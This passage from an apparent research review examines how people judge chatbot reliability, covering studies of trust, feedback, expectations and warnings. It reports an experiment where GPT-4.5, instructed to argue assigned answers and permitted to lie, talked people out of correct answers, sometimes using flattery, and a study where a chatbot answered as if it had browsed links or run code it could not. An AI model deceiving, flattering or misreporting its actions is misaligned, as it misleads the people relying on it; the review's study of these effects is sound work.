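where f is the model, x′ is a question whose answer the person has seen, x is a new question, and b is the probability the person then gives that the model will answer x correctly. The tenant might start by giving the chatbot a 60% chance of being right about rent increases and raise this to 75% after seeing a correct answer about deposits.

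These beliefs affect how well a model performs in practice, because people decide which questions to send it:

accuracy in use = sum over questions of (share of use that goes to the question) × (1 if the model answers it correctly, 0 if not)

A benchmark fixes the mix of questions in advance. In ordinary use, the mix depends on what people believe about the model, so a model that is better on every question can still do worse overall. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with arithmetic and calculus, but it could also happen with tenancy law. Suppose a tenant will face 30 questions over the year, and a newer chatbot can answer every question an older one can, plus some others.

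| Subject | Questions | Older chatbot would get right | Newer chatbot would get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Repairs | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Rent increases | 10 | 3 | 5 |

She tries each chatbot on one deposit question and one repair question. If the older one gets the repair question wrong, she will use it only for deposit questions and phone an advice office about everything else. If the newer one gets both right, she may conclude that it is reliable on tenancy law and ask it all 30 questions. The older chatbot is then right on 90% of the questions she sends it, and the newer one on 80%.

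Suppose that acting on a wrong answer costs her £200, and that a call costs £25 of her time and always gets the right answer. She loses £700 with the older chatbot (one error and 20 calls) and £1,200 with the newer one (six errors). Had she known that the newer chatbot was weak on rent increases, she would have phoned about those and lost only £450, less than with the older one.

### What people infer from a single answer

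To measure how people generalize from one answer to another question, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 responses about pairs of questions from 79 benchmark tasks, ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. People changed their estimates in fairly regular ways. BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned to predict from the text of two questions whether seeing one answered would change a person's estimate for the other. Its AUC was 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a prediction based only on whether the first answer was right. BERT predicted that people were more likely to change their estimate after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

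People sometimes wrongly infer from one correct answer that an AI system will get another question right. People who saw Llama-2, a 2023 model from Meta, correctly work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do a basic sum, but it got the sum wrong. Others saw it keep track of players swapping positions in a football match and expected it to solve an almost identical problem, but it failed.

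Vafa and colleagues used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs to compare eight models of that period. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569. The researchers also weighted wrong answers 99 times as heavily as right ones, to represent someone who would use a model only if they were at least 99% sure it would answer correctly. GPT-4 then came last, with 0.379, and a small model called Alpaca came first, with 0.392. They concluded that people can become overconfident in the most capable models when mistakes have serious consequences.

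This is weak evidence for such a striking conclusion. The gap between first and last place was 0.013, based on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The score is also not a proper scoring rule. With equal weights, it is one minus the average absolute difference between belief and outcome, which rewards exaggerated confidence. With the heavier weighting, it depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the wrong answers, and for all eight models they gave those answers a roughly 60% chance of being right. Someone that unsure would not use any of the models under a 99% rule. The tenancy example shows that a better model can do worse in use, but these data don't show how often this happens.

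### Questions that are hard for people and for models

Difficulty is a useful guide when people judge each other's abilities. A pupil who can solve equations can nearly always add, so a mistake in addition is a strong sign that the pupil will struggle with equations. In *Human Learning about AI Performance*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people reason about ChatGPT in the same way. They asked participants to estimate the percentage chance that ChatGPT had answered standardised maths questions correctly, and measured how difficult each question was by giving it to people.

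In the entry for *Human learning about AI performance* in a public register of social science trials, the researchers predicted that people would give ChatGPT a lower chance of correctly answering questions that are harder for humans. They also predicted that people would lose more confidence in its ability to answer hard questions after seeing it fail an easy question than after seeing it fail another hard one. People's initial beliefs and the way they updated them fitted these predictions, but ChatGPT's results were uncorrelated with how hard the questions were for humans.

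A user can estimate a model's average accuracy correctly and still give the wrong probability for almost every question. Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right, whether they are easy or hard for people, but a user expects it to get 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right. With equal numbers of each, the user's average forecast is correct. But their Brier score is 0.27, worse than the 0.21 they would get by forecasting 70% for every question.

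People also tend to expect a model to be good or bad at everything. Kelly and colleagues found that people expected an AI system's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not.

How hard a task is for people can be a better guide to a model's performance than it was in the ChatGPT experiment. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared people and models on word puzzles and found some overlap in which puzzles were hard, but with large exceptions. More than 80% of people found words such as "data" and "papa", while the models missed them more than 92% of the time. Difficulty seemed to match more closely between models than between any model and people. Seeing one model fail may therefore be a better warning about another model than a person's own sense of difficulty.

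*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that as models get better at reasoning, they solve more of the maths problems that people find hard, and how hard people find a problem becomes a worse guide to whether the models will fail. These models reason at length before answering, and they still reason for longer on problems that people find harder. A user who sees a chatbot reason for a long time may conclude that it is struggling, when the problem may only be one that people find hard.

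Changing a model's settings can also change which questions it gets wrong. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compared models' mistakes with nationwide error rates on ten years of maths questions from South Korea's university entrance exam. Giving a model more computing time to reason changed which questions it solved as well as how many. Someone who has learned where a chatbot fails in its fast mode may therefore have to relearn this for its slower mode.

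### Expectations set beforehand

People have usually heard something about a chatbot before they use it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested how far the resulting expectations last once people use the model. The researchers randomly assigned 162 people to one of six models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Before using it, a third of them saw a page that described their model accurately, a third saw a description of a stronger model, such as GPT-5 when they had GPT-3.5, and the rest saw a description of a weaker one. Everyone then used their model to recreate a picture, write to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

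Before using the model, people who expected a stronger one rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who expected a weaker one. Their ratings of its usefulness and ease of use were 4.21 and 3.96 out of 5. After the tasks, ratings fell among people who had seen an exaggerated description and rose among those who had seen an understated one, with larger changes when the description was less accurate.

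Morabito and colleagues say that use narrowed the gap but did not close it. However, they give average ratings only from before the tasks, and they do not test the remaining gap. They also describe the first ratings as coming before people saw the description. If that were right, the description could not have caused the initial gap, and regression to the mean could explain why it narrowed. They probably described the order wrongly, because a difference in intelligence ratings this large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand experiments, but this needs confirming.

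The changes in people's ratings were unrelated to the quality of the work they produced, but were related to whether they felt that the model had met their expectations, with standardised coefficients of about 0.5. The researchers conclude that people's evaluations reflect what they were told at least as much as how the model performs. However, GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades correlated at only 0.30 with human raters' grades, so a modest effect of quality would have been hard to detect. Saying that a model exceeded expectations is also close to saying that one's opinion of it has improved.

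People's expectations of a model can also affect how they use it, so two people can see different samples of the same chatbot's behaviour. In the acronym task, people who expected a stronger model sent more messages, but shorter ones, and their final acronyms were closer to the model's own wording. Those who expected a weaker model wrote longer messages and contributed more themselves.

A conversation may also fail to correct a false belief about what a chatbot can do. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, studied 11,429 conversations about programming from 2023 and 2024 with a chatbot that could not browse the web, run code or remember earlier sessions. In 450 of them, the user asked for something that assumed such an ability, for example by giving the chatbot a link to read, though some users may have been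 testing what it could do. The chatbot explicitly refused in only a minority of these conversations. In others it gave a qualified answer or answered as if it had done what the user asked, which could strengthen the false belief. Many chatbots now have some of these abilities, so people with outdated expectations could also underestimate what a chatbot can do.

### Forecasting a chatbot's character

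A chatbot's manner depends partly on its "system prompt", the written instructions that a company or user gives it before a conversation. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) had 80 people write system prompts for an emotional-support chatbot and predict how strongly it would show traits such as empathy, honesty and flattery. The chatbot ran on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model.

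The researchers did not check these predictions against the chatbot's replies. They computed a score for each trait from the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text:

1. They had the model answer a set of questions under instructions to show a trait, such as empathy, and again under instructions to show its opposite.
2. They averaged the activations for each set of answers and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of possible activations.
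3. They measured how far the activations produced by a participant's instructions lay along that direction, and put the result on a common scale.

People's predictions differed significantly from these scores for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They expected the chatbot to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest, and less flattering, than its scores indicated. But predictions were positively correlated with scores for all 15 traits, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. People therefore had some idea of which instructions would produce a more empathetic chatbot, although they misjudged how empathetic it would be. The size of the errors is uncertain, partly because the researchers had to convert coarse ratings to the scale of the scores.

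About half of the participants then saw their chatbot's scores in a circular chart. They had already made their predictions, so the study could not show whether seeing the chart first would have improved those predictions. The group that saw the chart later reported more trust in the chatbot than the other participants did (5.60 compared with 5.13 out of 7). But their trust had not risen significantly more since the start, so the chart may not have caused the difference.

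### Showing people the model's internal state

In 2026, Karny and the same two colleagues tested the chart more directly, with 246 people and a somewhat larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. They gave participants the chatbot's instructions and asked them to rate the chatbot on six traits, such as whether it would be toxic or respectful. Participants then talked with it for ten minutes and rated it again. Nobody saw a chart in this first session. The table shows how far people's ratings typically were from the scores implied by the instructions, on a scale from −1 to 1.

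| Chatbot | Error before talking | Error after talking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Role-playing character | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Talking with the chatbot did not bring people's ratings closer to its scores. Its behaviour could have changed during the conversation, but the errors were about as large (0.64 and 0.69) when the researchers instead compared the ratings with its average scores over the whole conversation.

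In a second session, participants talked with the other chatbot. A third again saw no chart, a third saw a fixed chart based on the instructions, and a third saw a chart that updated after every message and highlighted the largest change. The table gives the reduction in error as Cohen's d, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Comparison | Reduction in error (Cohen's d) |
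|---|---|
| Either chart or none, before talking | 0.49 |
| Either chart or none, after talking | 0.36 |
| Updating chart or fixed chart, after talking | 0.32 |

These effects are modest. A d of 0.36 means that a typical person with a chart made a smaller error than about 64% of the people without one. Only the people without a chart became significantly more confident that they could predict the chatbot, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, but the researchers did not compare the groups' changes directly.

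The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers computed the correct answers from the same activations that the charts displayed. Before the conversation, the chart showed participants the scores they were trying to predict, and Karny and colleagues treat the predictions made at this stage mainly as a check that people understood the chart. After the conversation, participants had to combine what they had seen over many messages, but they could still have done well by simply trusting the chart.

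One participant asked for advice about making friends and about narrating audiobooks, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The chatbot's internal score for empathy was negative at every turn, so the study counted the rating as a large error. Yet if the replies were kind, the participant had judged the chatbot's behaviour correctly. The researchers had checked that the scores rose when the instructions called for more of a trait, but this doesn't establish that the scores match how readers would judge the replies.

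Differences in how people use a rating scale may also account for much of the error. If a chatbot scores 0.2 on every trait and someone predicts 0.8, they have the right direction every time but an error of 0.6, about the same as the average participant's. Someone who left every slider in the middle would have an error of only 0.2, despite having predicted nothing. A fairer test would compare people's predictions with the average rating that independent readers gave the chatbot's replies on the same scale.

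People can sometimes notice a change in behaviour from the text alone. One participant had a fixed chart that described the chatbot as slightly empathetic. After the conversation turned to retirement savings, the chatbot's empathy score dropped sharply, but the chart did not change. The participant ignored the chart, called the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring", and rated its empathy close to the new score.

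### Forecasting what an AI system will do for someone

An AI agent is a system that takes actions on a person's behalf, such as sending emails or making purchases. Wrongly predicting what an agent will do can lead to more harm than wrongly predicting an answer, because the agent may act before anyone checks. Few experiments seem to have asked people to predict an agent's actions. The closest is in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), although the model in that study made single choices and did not carry out a task.

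In a study run in January 2025, 300 Americans made choices about money, such as how much to bet on a 35% chance of tripling it and how much to give to a stranger. They then predicted the average choice GPT-4o made when told to decide for a busy user. They saw the exact instructions given to the model and earned 10 cents for each prediction within 10% of the right answer.

In all nine problems that participants had also faced, their average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to the average human choice than to the model's. Individuals also tended to predict that the model would choose as they had. He and colleagues found no evidence that people with more experience of AI made better predictions.

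In a later experiment, 300 other people predicted each other's choices instead. They projected their own preferences to about the same degree, but their predictions were far more accurate. Assuming that others are like oneself works better for predicting people, who are on average fairly similar to one another.

GPT-4o had to answer without reasoning first, and newer models' choices may be closer to what people expect. People's tendency to assume that a model shares their own preferences is likely to last longer than this gap. If a cautious person and a bold one each expect the same model to share their attitude to risk, at least one of them must be wrong, however good the model is.

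He and colleagues also show mathematically that improving a model can leave such users worse off. Suppose a tenant in arrears needs to choose a monthly repayment. Her own rule of thumb typically misses the best figure by £10. The chatbot typically misses it by £30, but she expects it to miss by only £12, so she uses her own rule. A new version misses by £20, but she expects it to miss by £8. She therefore switches to the chatbot, which is still less accurate than her own rule, and her typical error rises from £10 to £20.

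Predicting how a model's behaviour will carry over to new situations is difficult for AI systems too. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 to predict how training a model towards one tendency would affect its other tendencies. The best forecasts correlated with the results at about 0.35. Forecasts that assumed the tendencies go together as they do in human psychology did almost as well, at 0.32, so comparing models with people is somewhat useful. But the effects of the same training on other models predicted the results better than any of Claude's forecasts.

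The housing charity could study forecasts about agents by adapting the design of *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), in which people watched simple scripted characters move around a grid and predicted their next five moves. The charity could show tenants three complete email negotiations by an agent and the first half of a fourth, then ask them to estimate the probability that the agent will reveal the tenant's savings, accept an offer above her limit, or send a reply without asking her. It could then run the second half many times and compare these forecasts with how often the agent did each.

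## What people learn from repeated conversations, with and without feedback

People rarely use a chatbot only once. The tenant may ask about her deposit in March, a broken boiler in May and a rent increase in July. If she finds out which answers were right, she can adjust how much she relies on the next one. Often she won't find out, and has only the conversations to judge by. Jones and colleagues studied both situations in four experiments reported in November 2026.

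### Five conversations with one adviser

The first two experiments worked as follows:

1. Each participant answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. One question asked whether the water in a pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool. (It falls.)
2. The participant then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each. The adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, with hidden instructions to argue for an assigned answer and permission to lie.
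3. In the first four conversations the adviser built up a record. It argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.
4. In the fifth conversation it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the participant then answered again.

The 123 students in Experiment 1 learned the correct answer after every conversation, while the 128 students in Experiment 2 never learned it. The table shows how many students in each experiment adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

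| Adviser's record | With feedback (Experiment 1) | Without feedback (Experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

With feedback, people relied much less on the adviser that had always been wrong than on the one that had always been right. Without feedback, there was no visible difference in how much people relied on the two advisers. The groups in Experiment 2 had 35 to 50 people, so a true gap of about ten percentage points could have gone unnoticed, but one as large as in Experiment 1 would have shown up.

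After an adviser had been wrong four times, 61% of people still followed it on the fifth question. They knew little about that question, and their average confidence was only 21%. They had been very sure of their answers to the first four, and by the fourth conversation only 35% of those who disagreed with the adviser gave in to it. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of people would have changed their answer to the fifth question by chance, so the adviser still had some influence, but it doesn't account for the full 61%.

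The fifth conversation in Experiment 1 also made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while the share of right answers went from 51% to 47%. If 0% on the confidence scale means a coin toss and 100% means certainty, as the researchers assume when they calculate chance, people's estimates of their chance of being right rose from about 60% to 88%. The adviser argued for the truth in only about half of these conversations, whatever its record, so following it could not have helped people on average, though they had no way of knowing that.

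### Talking people out of right answers

Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, so the comparison no longer relied on two experiments run at different times. It also compared conversations to one-line hints that named an answer without giving reasons. This time the last question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer to it.

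| Type of advice | Feedback? | Adopted the wrong answer from an always-right adviser | Adopted it from an always-wrong adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record again made no significant difference. With about 50 people in each conversation group, the result rules out a large advantage for the adviser with the better record, but an advantage of up to about ten points remains possible.

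Conversations changed people's answers more often than hints did (42% compared with 17%), but feedback about the adviser's record had a similar effect on the odds that people followed the advice in both cases. Jones and colleagues infer that people used the record much as they would use a barometer's, and that conversation was also persuasive in itself. They found no firm evidence that five friendly exchanges built a special kind of trust. The record did affect the change in people's confidence, a secondary measure, more in conversations than with hints, but this difference was barely statistically significant.

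Jones and colleagues reasonably describe the gap between 67% and 21% as people learning to trust helpful models more. But everyone counted in the 67% had given up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. Although a good record is a reason to rely on an adviser, it also makes the adviser's first error more dangerous.

### Trust that starts high

The researchers concluded that trust in the adviser starts high and then falls, though they had expected people to be wary at first and to rely on it more as it proved reliable. In Experiment 2, about nine people in ten followed the adviser even though nobody had told them it was ever right. In Experiment 1, among people who disagreed with the adviser, reliance fell between the first and fourth conversations from 56% to 35% for the adviser that was always wrong, and from 77% to 54% for the one that was right half the time.

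Earlier research on advice found a similar asymmetry. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) reported in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

Hearing that the adviser was right probably did increase people's reliance on it, so "not gained" is slightly too strong. In Experiment 3, 67% of people who had learned that the adviser was right four times followed it in the last conversation, compared with 38% of those who had the same adviser but no feedback, a difference of about three standard errors. In the other experiments, reliance was already so high that it had little room to rise.

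Starting with high trust in a chatbot is not necessarily a mistake. Most participants had probably used chatbots before, and a tenant who at first follows nine in ten answers from a chatbot that is right 90% of the time is relying on it about the right amount. But if her trust falls only when she learns of an error, she will rely just as much on a less accurate chatbot as long as she doesn't learn of its errors.

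### Noticing errors without losing trust

After the conversations in Experiment 2, participants rated how often the adviser had said something wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave the always-right adviser 3.0 and the other two 4.0. So they had noticed some difference between the advisers even though nobody had told them the answers, but they relied on all three equally.

People's behaviour in the first four conversations also shows that they noticed. When the adviser disagreed with them, they adopted 83% of the always-right adviser's answers and 53% of the always-wrong one's. This difference appeared in the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, so people seem to have been reacting to the arguments. They resisted some bad arguments, but this didn't change how they approached the next conversation.

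Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. They also suggest that people may have rated the adviser as wrong more often because they remembered rejecting its advice. It may also matter that people knew little about the last question, since even an adviser they doubted could be a better guide than their own near-guess.

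People seem slow to lower their trust in a machine when they only suspect it is wrong. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports that when a very reliable machine suddenly gave implausible advice, people who had not yet received feedback on that advice moved about 50% of the way from their own estimate to the machine's, compared with 59% on the previous question.

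Even with feedback, people could not tell why the adviser was wrong. In Experiment 1, they thought the always-wrong adviser was about equally likely to be making honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) or to have been instructed to mislead them (5.9). An adviser that makes honest mistakes should do well on easy questions, while one instructed to mislead could be wrong about anything.

### When the truth had an advantage

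People could partly protect themselves without feedback if false claims were harder to defend than true ones. Jones and colleagues looked for this difference in 677 conversations in which the AI adviser disagreed with the participant and its record didn't indicate whether it was right. The adviser persuaded participants 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood.

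The advantage grew with people's confidence in their original answer, from about one percentage point at 50% confidence to about 17 points at 90%. Most of the increase came from people who were right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the adviser's estimated success fell from 82% to 60%. Among people who were wrong, it fell only from 83% to 77%.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also found that confident people rely less on AI advice. In one of its experiments, people adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own answer and 36% of the time when they were most confident.

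In Experiment 3, one-line hints gave true claims no advantage over false ones, even when people were confident. The exchange of arguments therefore seems to matter, perhaps because it exposes contradictions. One false claim was that a sourdough starter that doubles every day reaches half its day-10 size on day 5, when it actually does so on day 9. The AI gave up defending this claim in 54% of the conversations where it had to. Such concessions account for part of the advantage of true claims, since without the conversations that contained them, the overall difference between true and false claims fell just short of significance.

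This protection is weakest on the unfamiliar subjects where people most need a chatbot's help. Confidence was also a poor sign of knowledge on these deliberately tricky questions, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who described themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, though those who said they enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

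The adviser was more likely to succeed when its first message flattered the participant. But the flattery was not randomly assigned, so the adviser may have flattered people because they already seemed ready to agree.

### AI advisers and human advisers

In Experiment 4, the researchers recruited American adults online and had some of them act as advisers. The others talked with either a human adviser or GPT-5, without being told which. Everyone who received advice also got feedback, and their adviser was right in either all or half of the first four conversations.

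Across all five conversations, people ended up with the AI's assigned answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. In first conversations where the adviser disagreed with the participant, the AI already led, 83% to 50%.

| Adviser | Followed in the last conversation after a perfect record | After being right half the time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 55% |
| Human | 51% | 45% |

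A perfect record made a large difference for the AI but no significant difference for the human advisers. One reason may be that the humans explained themselves badly even when they were right. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they argued for a true answer, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. Someone who hears a muddled argument for an answer that turns out to be correct may conclude that the adviser was lucky.

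Jones and colleagues write that participants "trusted" the AI more than people, but the study mainly compared arguing skill. The human advisers were ordinary members of the public who had to defend an answer they had not chosen, which contradicted their own about half the time. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Participants who talked with a human were about as likely to be persuaded whether they believed the adviser was a human or an AI, so the label seems to have mattered little. The result may not apply to a tenant choosing between a chatbot and a housing lawyer.

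### Judging an adviser without being told the answers

Earlier experiments found that people can tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback. Yaniv and Kleinberger asked people to estimate the years of historical events and gave them an adviser's best guess with a range around it. People could recognize a poor adviser by a very wide range or an absurd guess.

Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, proposed a more general method. People can check how often an adviser agrees with them, giving more weight to the cases where they are sure of their own answer. If a question has two options and the two parties make their errors independently, then

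agreement rate = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

where a is the person's own accuracy and b is the adviser's. Suppose the tenant tests two chatbots on a subject where she is right 90% of the time. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time will agree with her on 86% of questions, and one that is right 70% of the time on 66%. On a subject where she is right only 55% of the time, the figures are 54.5% and 52%, and she could ask hundreds of questions without telling the chatbots apart.

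Pescetelli and Yeung had 46 people judge which of two boxes contained more dots, with advice from four virtual advisers who appeared as photographs with voices. Two of the advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Each participant met each adviser about 100 times. The more accurate advisers influenced people more, even among the half of participants who got no feedback after each judgement.

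The method fails when an adviser's agreement doesn't depend on its accuracy. In a second experiment with 46 other people, Pescetelli and Yeung varied agreement and accuracy separately. Without feedback, people's ratings of the advisers followed only agreement, while the advisers' influence on them followed both. Jones and colleagues found the reverse in their Experiment 2, where ratings reflected some of the difference in accuracy and behaviour did not. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that agreement also matters with AI systems. When people had no information about a system's performance, its agreement with them on cases they felt sure about affected how much they relied on it.

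Jones and colleagues give several reasons why their participants learned less:

- They had deliberately removed the agreement cue. Whatever its record, the adviser agreed with the participant in two of the first four conversations, and participants were very sure of all four answers.
- A choice between two options reveals less than a numerical estimate, which can be absurdly far off.
- An adviser that can talk can cover an implausible answer with rhetoric, invented explanations and a confident tone.

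The number of encounters probably matters too. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, let people choose between two advisers after trying both. Without feedback, people who had judged dots 60 times with each adviser chose the more accurate one 57% of the time. Those who had answered 15 history questions with each chose it 45% of the time, no different from chance, but people given feedback on the same task chose it 67% of the time. When one adviser was accurate and the other tended to agree with the participant, people chose the accurate one 83% of the time with feedback and were evenly split on average without it.

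In Experiments 2 and 3, people learned almost nothing lasting from the arguments alone. A tenant might still learn something by testing a chatbot on a subject she knows well, but she should ask without revealing what she thinks, because chatbots tend to agree with their users.

### What the experiments leave open

The adviser in these experiments differed from an ordinary chatbot, which is designed to answer correctly but sometimes fails. To be wrong every time on two-option questions, an adviser must be able to identify the right answer and avoid it. Accidental errors may be easier to spot, because a model without the right answer may hedge or contradict itself. They may also be harder to spot, because they are rarer and mixed in with many good answers. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are also weaker than the models of late 2026, which may argue more skilfully for either answer.

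The conversations were short, averaging little more than a minute in Experiment 1, and all five took place in one sitting. Nobody earned money for right answers, and the participants in the first three experiments were students at one American university. Every group in Experiment 4 received feedback, so the finding that people don't learn without it comes only from the students.

Participants also got unusually good feedback, which came immediately and from a source they had no reason to doubt. By contrast, a tenant who follows a chatbot's advice and loses a deposit dispute may not find out for months, and she may have lost because of a missing receipt rather than the advice.

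The researchers recorded whether people adopted each answer and how sure they then felt, but not how likely they thought the adviser was to be right next time. The ratings in Experiment 2 suggest that this belief changed somewhat. The housing charity could measure it by using a chatbot whose errors occur naturally and asking tenants, before each new conversation, for the probability that it will be right.

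### People who use a system for weeks or months

Studies of regular users cover longer periods, but the ones below measured trust without comparing it to the system's accuracy. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students learning to use GitHub Copilot, a tool that writes code.

| Change in trust | After first use | After extended use |
|---|---|---|
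| Rose | 49% | 39% |
| Stayed the same | 34% | 24% |
| Fell | 17% | 37% |

Trust fell more often after extended use, which is consistent with people losing trust as they discover errors. Programmers also get more feedback than most users, because faulty code often fails when they run it. But nearly two in five students came to trust the tool more, and the figures don't show which group had the more accurate view.

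Other evidence points towards growing reliance. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which surveyed people's use of AI in three waves, suggests that they may have come to rely on it too much for complex technical tasks, trusting it beyond what they could verify. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) found that university students who were frequent users of ChatGPT trusted it more than those who used it less. Use may have raised their trust, or those who already trusted it may have used it more. Students' overall trust correlated most strongly with their confidence in its ability to give references, a task at which it was known to be inaccurate. Students who never look up the references get no feedback on their accuracy, however long they use ChatGPT.

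Some users also check less than they say. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, some participants said they fully verified a model's output but also described accepting its summaries without question.

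## Ways to make a conversation improve forecasts

Repeated use teaches people little about a chatbot's reliability unless they find out which answers were right. Users, chatbot designers and evaluators such as the housing charity can take steps before, during or after a conversation to improve forecasts of its reliability.

### Warnings and disclaimers

A warning is the easiest measure to add, but it may not change people's estimates. In October 2023, 508 people in Germany read a chat in which a fictional chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. About half had first seen a notice that its data sources were unknown and that its answers might be of poor quality. The notice did not significantly change how trustworthy they found the chatbot. Many people seem to have overlooked it, since 55% of participants failed a check on whether they had received this information. However,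 the result was similar among those who passed.

A reminder beside each answer may work better. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimate the number of beans or sweets in two jars. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was right about half the time. One group saw plain advice. The others saw advice with a reminder to verify it, advice with low-confidence words highlighted in colour, or an argument that didn't state which answer it supported.

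The table shows what people did on the logic questions when they disagreed with the advice. The last two columns use these rates to estimate how often people would correctly follow or reject the advice if it were right in 50% or 90% of disagreements.

| Form of advice | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right choices, advice 50% right | Right choices, advice 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
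| Plain | 66% | 44% | 55% | 64% |
| With reminder | 71% | 56% | 64% | 70% |
| With highlighting | 52% | 62% | 57% | 53% |
| Answer left out | 58% | 63% | 61% | 59% |

Only the reminder made people significantly more selective, and even it did not do so on the jars. Leaving out the answer and highlighting mostly made people reject more advice, which would do harm if the advice were usually right. However, the drops in how often people followed correct advice were not statistically significant. Bo and colleagues also doubt that a fixed reminder would keep working, because people learn to ignore warnings they see constantly.

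Telling people to be suspicious of an AI system's advice can make them perform worse. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), 131 people classified images with advice from a simulated AI system that became less accurate partway through. Those told to stay sceptical and review every piece of advice did worse than those given neutral instructions.

### When a warning lowers trust in every answer

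Many of these measures fail because they make people doubt right answers as much as wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a user gives every answer an 80% chance of being right. After a warning, she lowers her estimate for every answer to 60%.

| Average squared error | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| On the 20 wrong answers | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| On the 80 right answers | 0.04 | 0.16 |
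| On all answers (Brier score) | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Her forecasts have become worse overall, and she still cannot tell which answers are wrong, yet the warning would appear to work in a study that tested only wrong answers.

Something similar seems to have happened to Estonian school leavers in an experiment reported in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025). The students solved eight maths puzzles with advice from GPT-4o, half of which was wrong. Beforehand, 19 of them had spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it, while the other 17 had read only a short introduction.

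| Students | Accepted wrong advice | Accepted right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Short introduction | 55.9% | 80.9% |
| Longer text | 48.7% | 63.2% |

The students accepted both right and wrong advice less often, but only the fall for right advice, which was larger, was statistically significant. The gap between the two acceptance rates shrank from 25 percentage points to 14, so the students became more doubtful but no better at telling right advice from wrong. With only 36 students, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

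A longer lesson with practice may do better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 French pupils who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who had not. In the workshop, pupils predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, and judged the result. Two days later, all the pupils used chatbots to solve science problems, with suggested prompts that were sometimes too vague. Workshop pupils accepted fewer of the vague prompts (51.5% compared with 66.7%) but nearly as many of the good ones (74.4% compared with 79.2%). When they used a vague prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other pupils.

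These pupils seem to have become more selective, not just more suspicious. But which classes attended the workshop depended on the school's timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Two days is also a short time over which to judge whether pupils remember a lesson.

### Accuracy figures for the task at hand

A published success rate gives people a more specific starting point than a vague reason for caution. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites earlier experiments which found that information about a system's accuracy could increase reliance on it. Greater reliance is an improvement if people had underestimated the system, but a mistake if the success rate was measured on easier questions than theirs.

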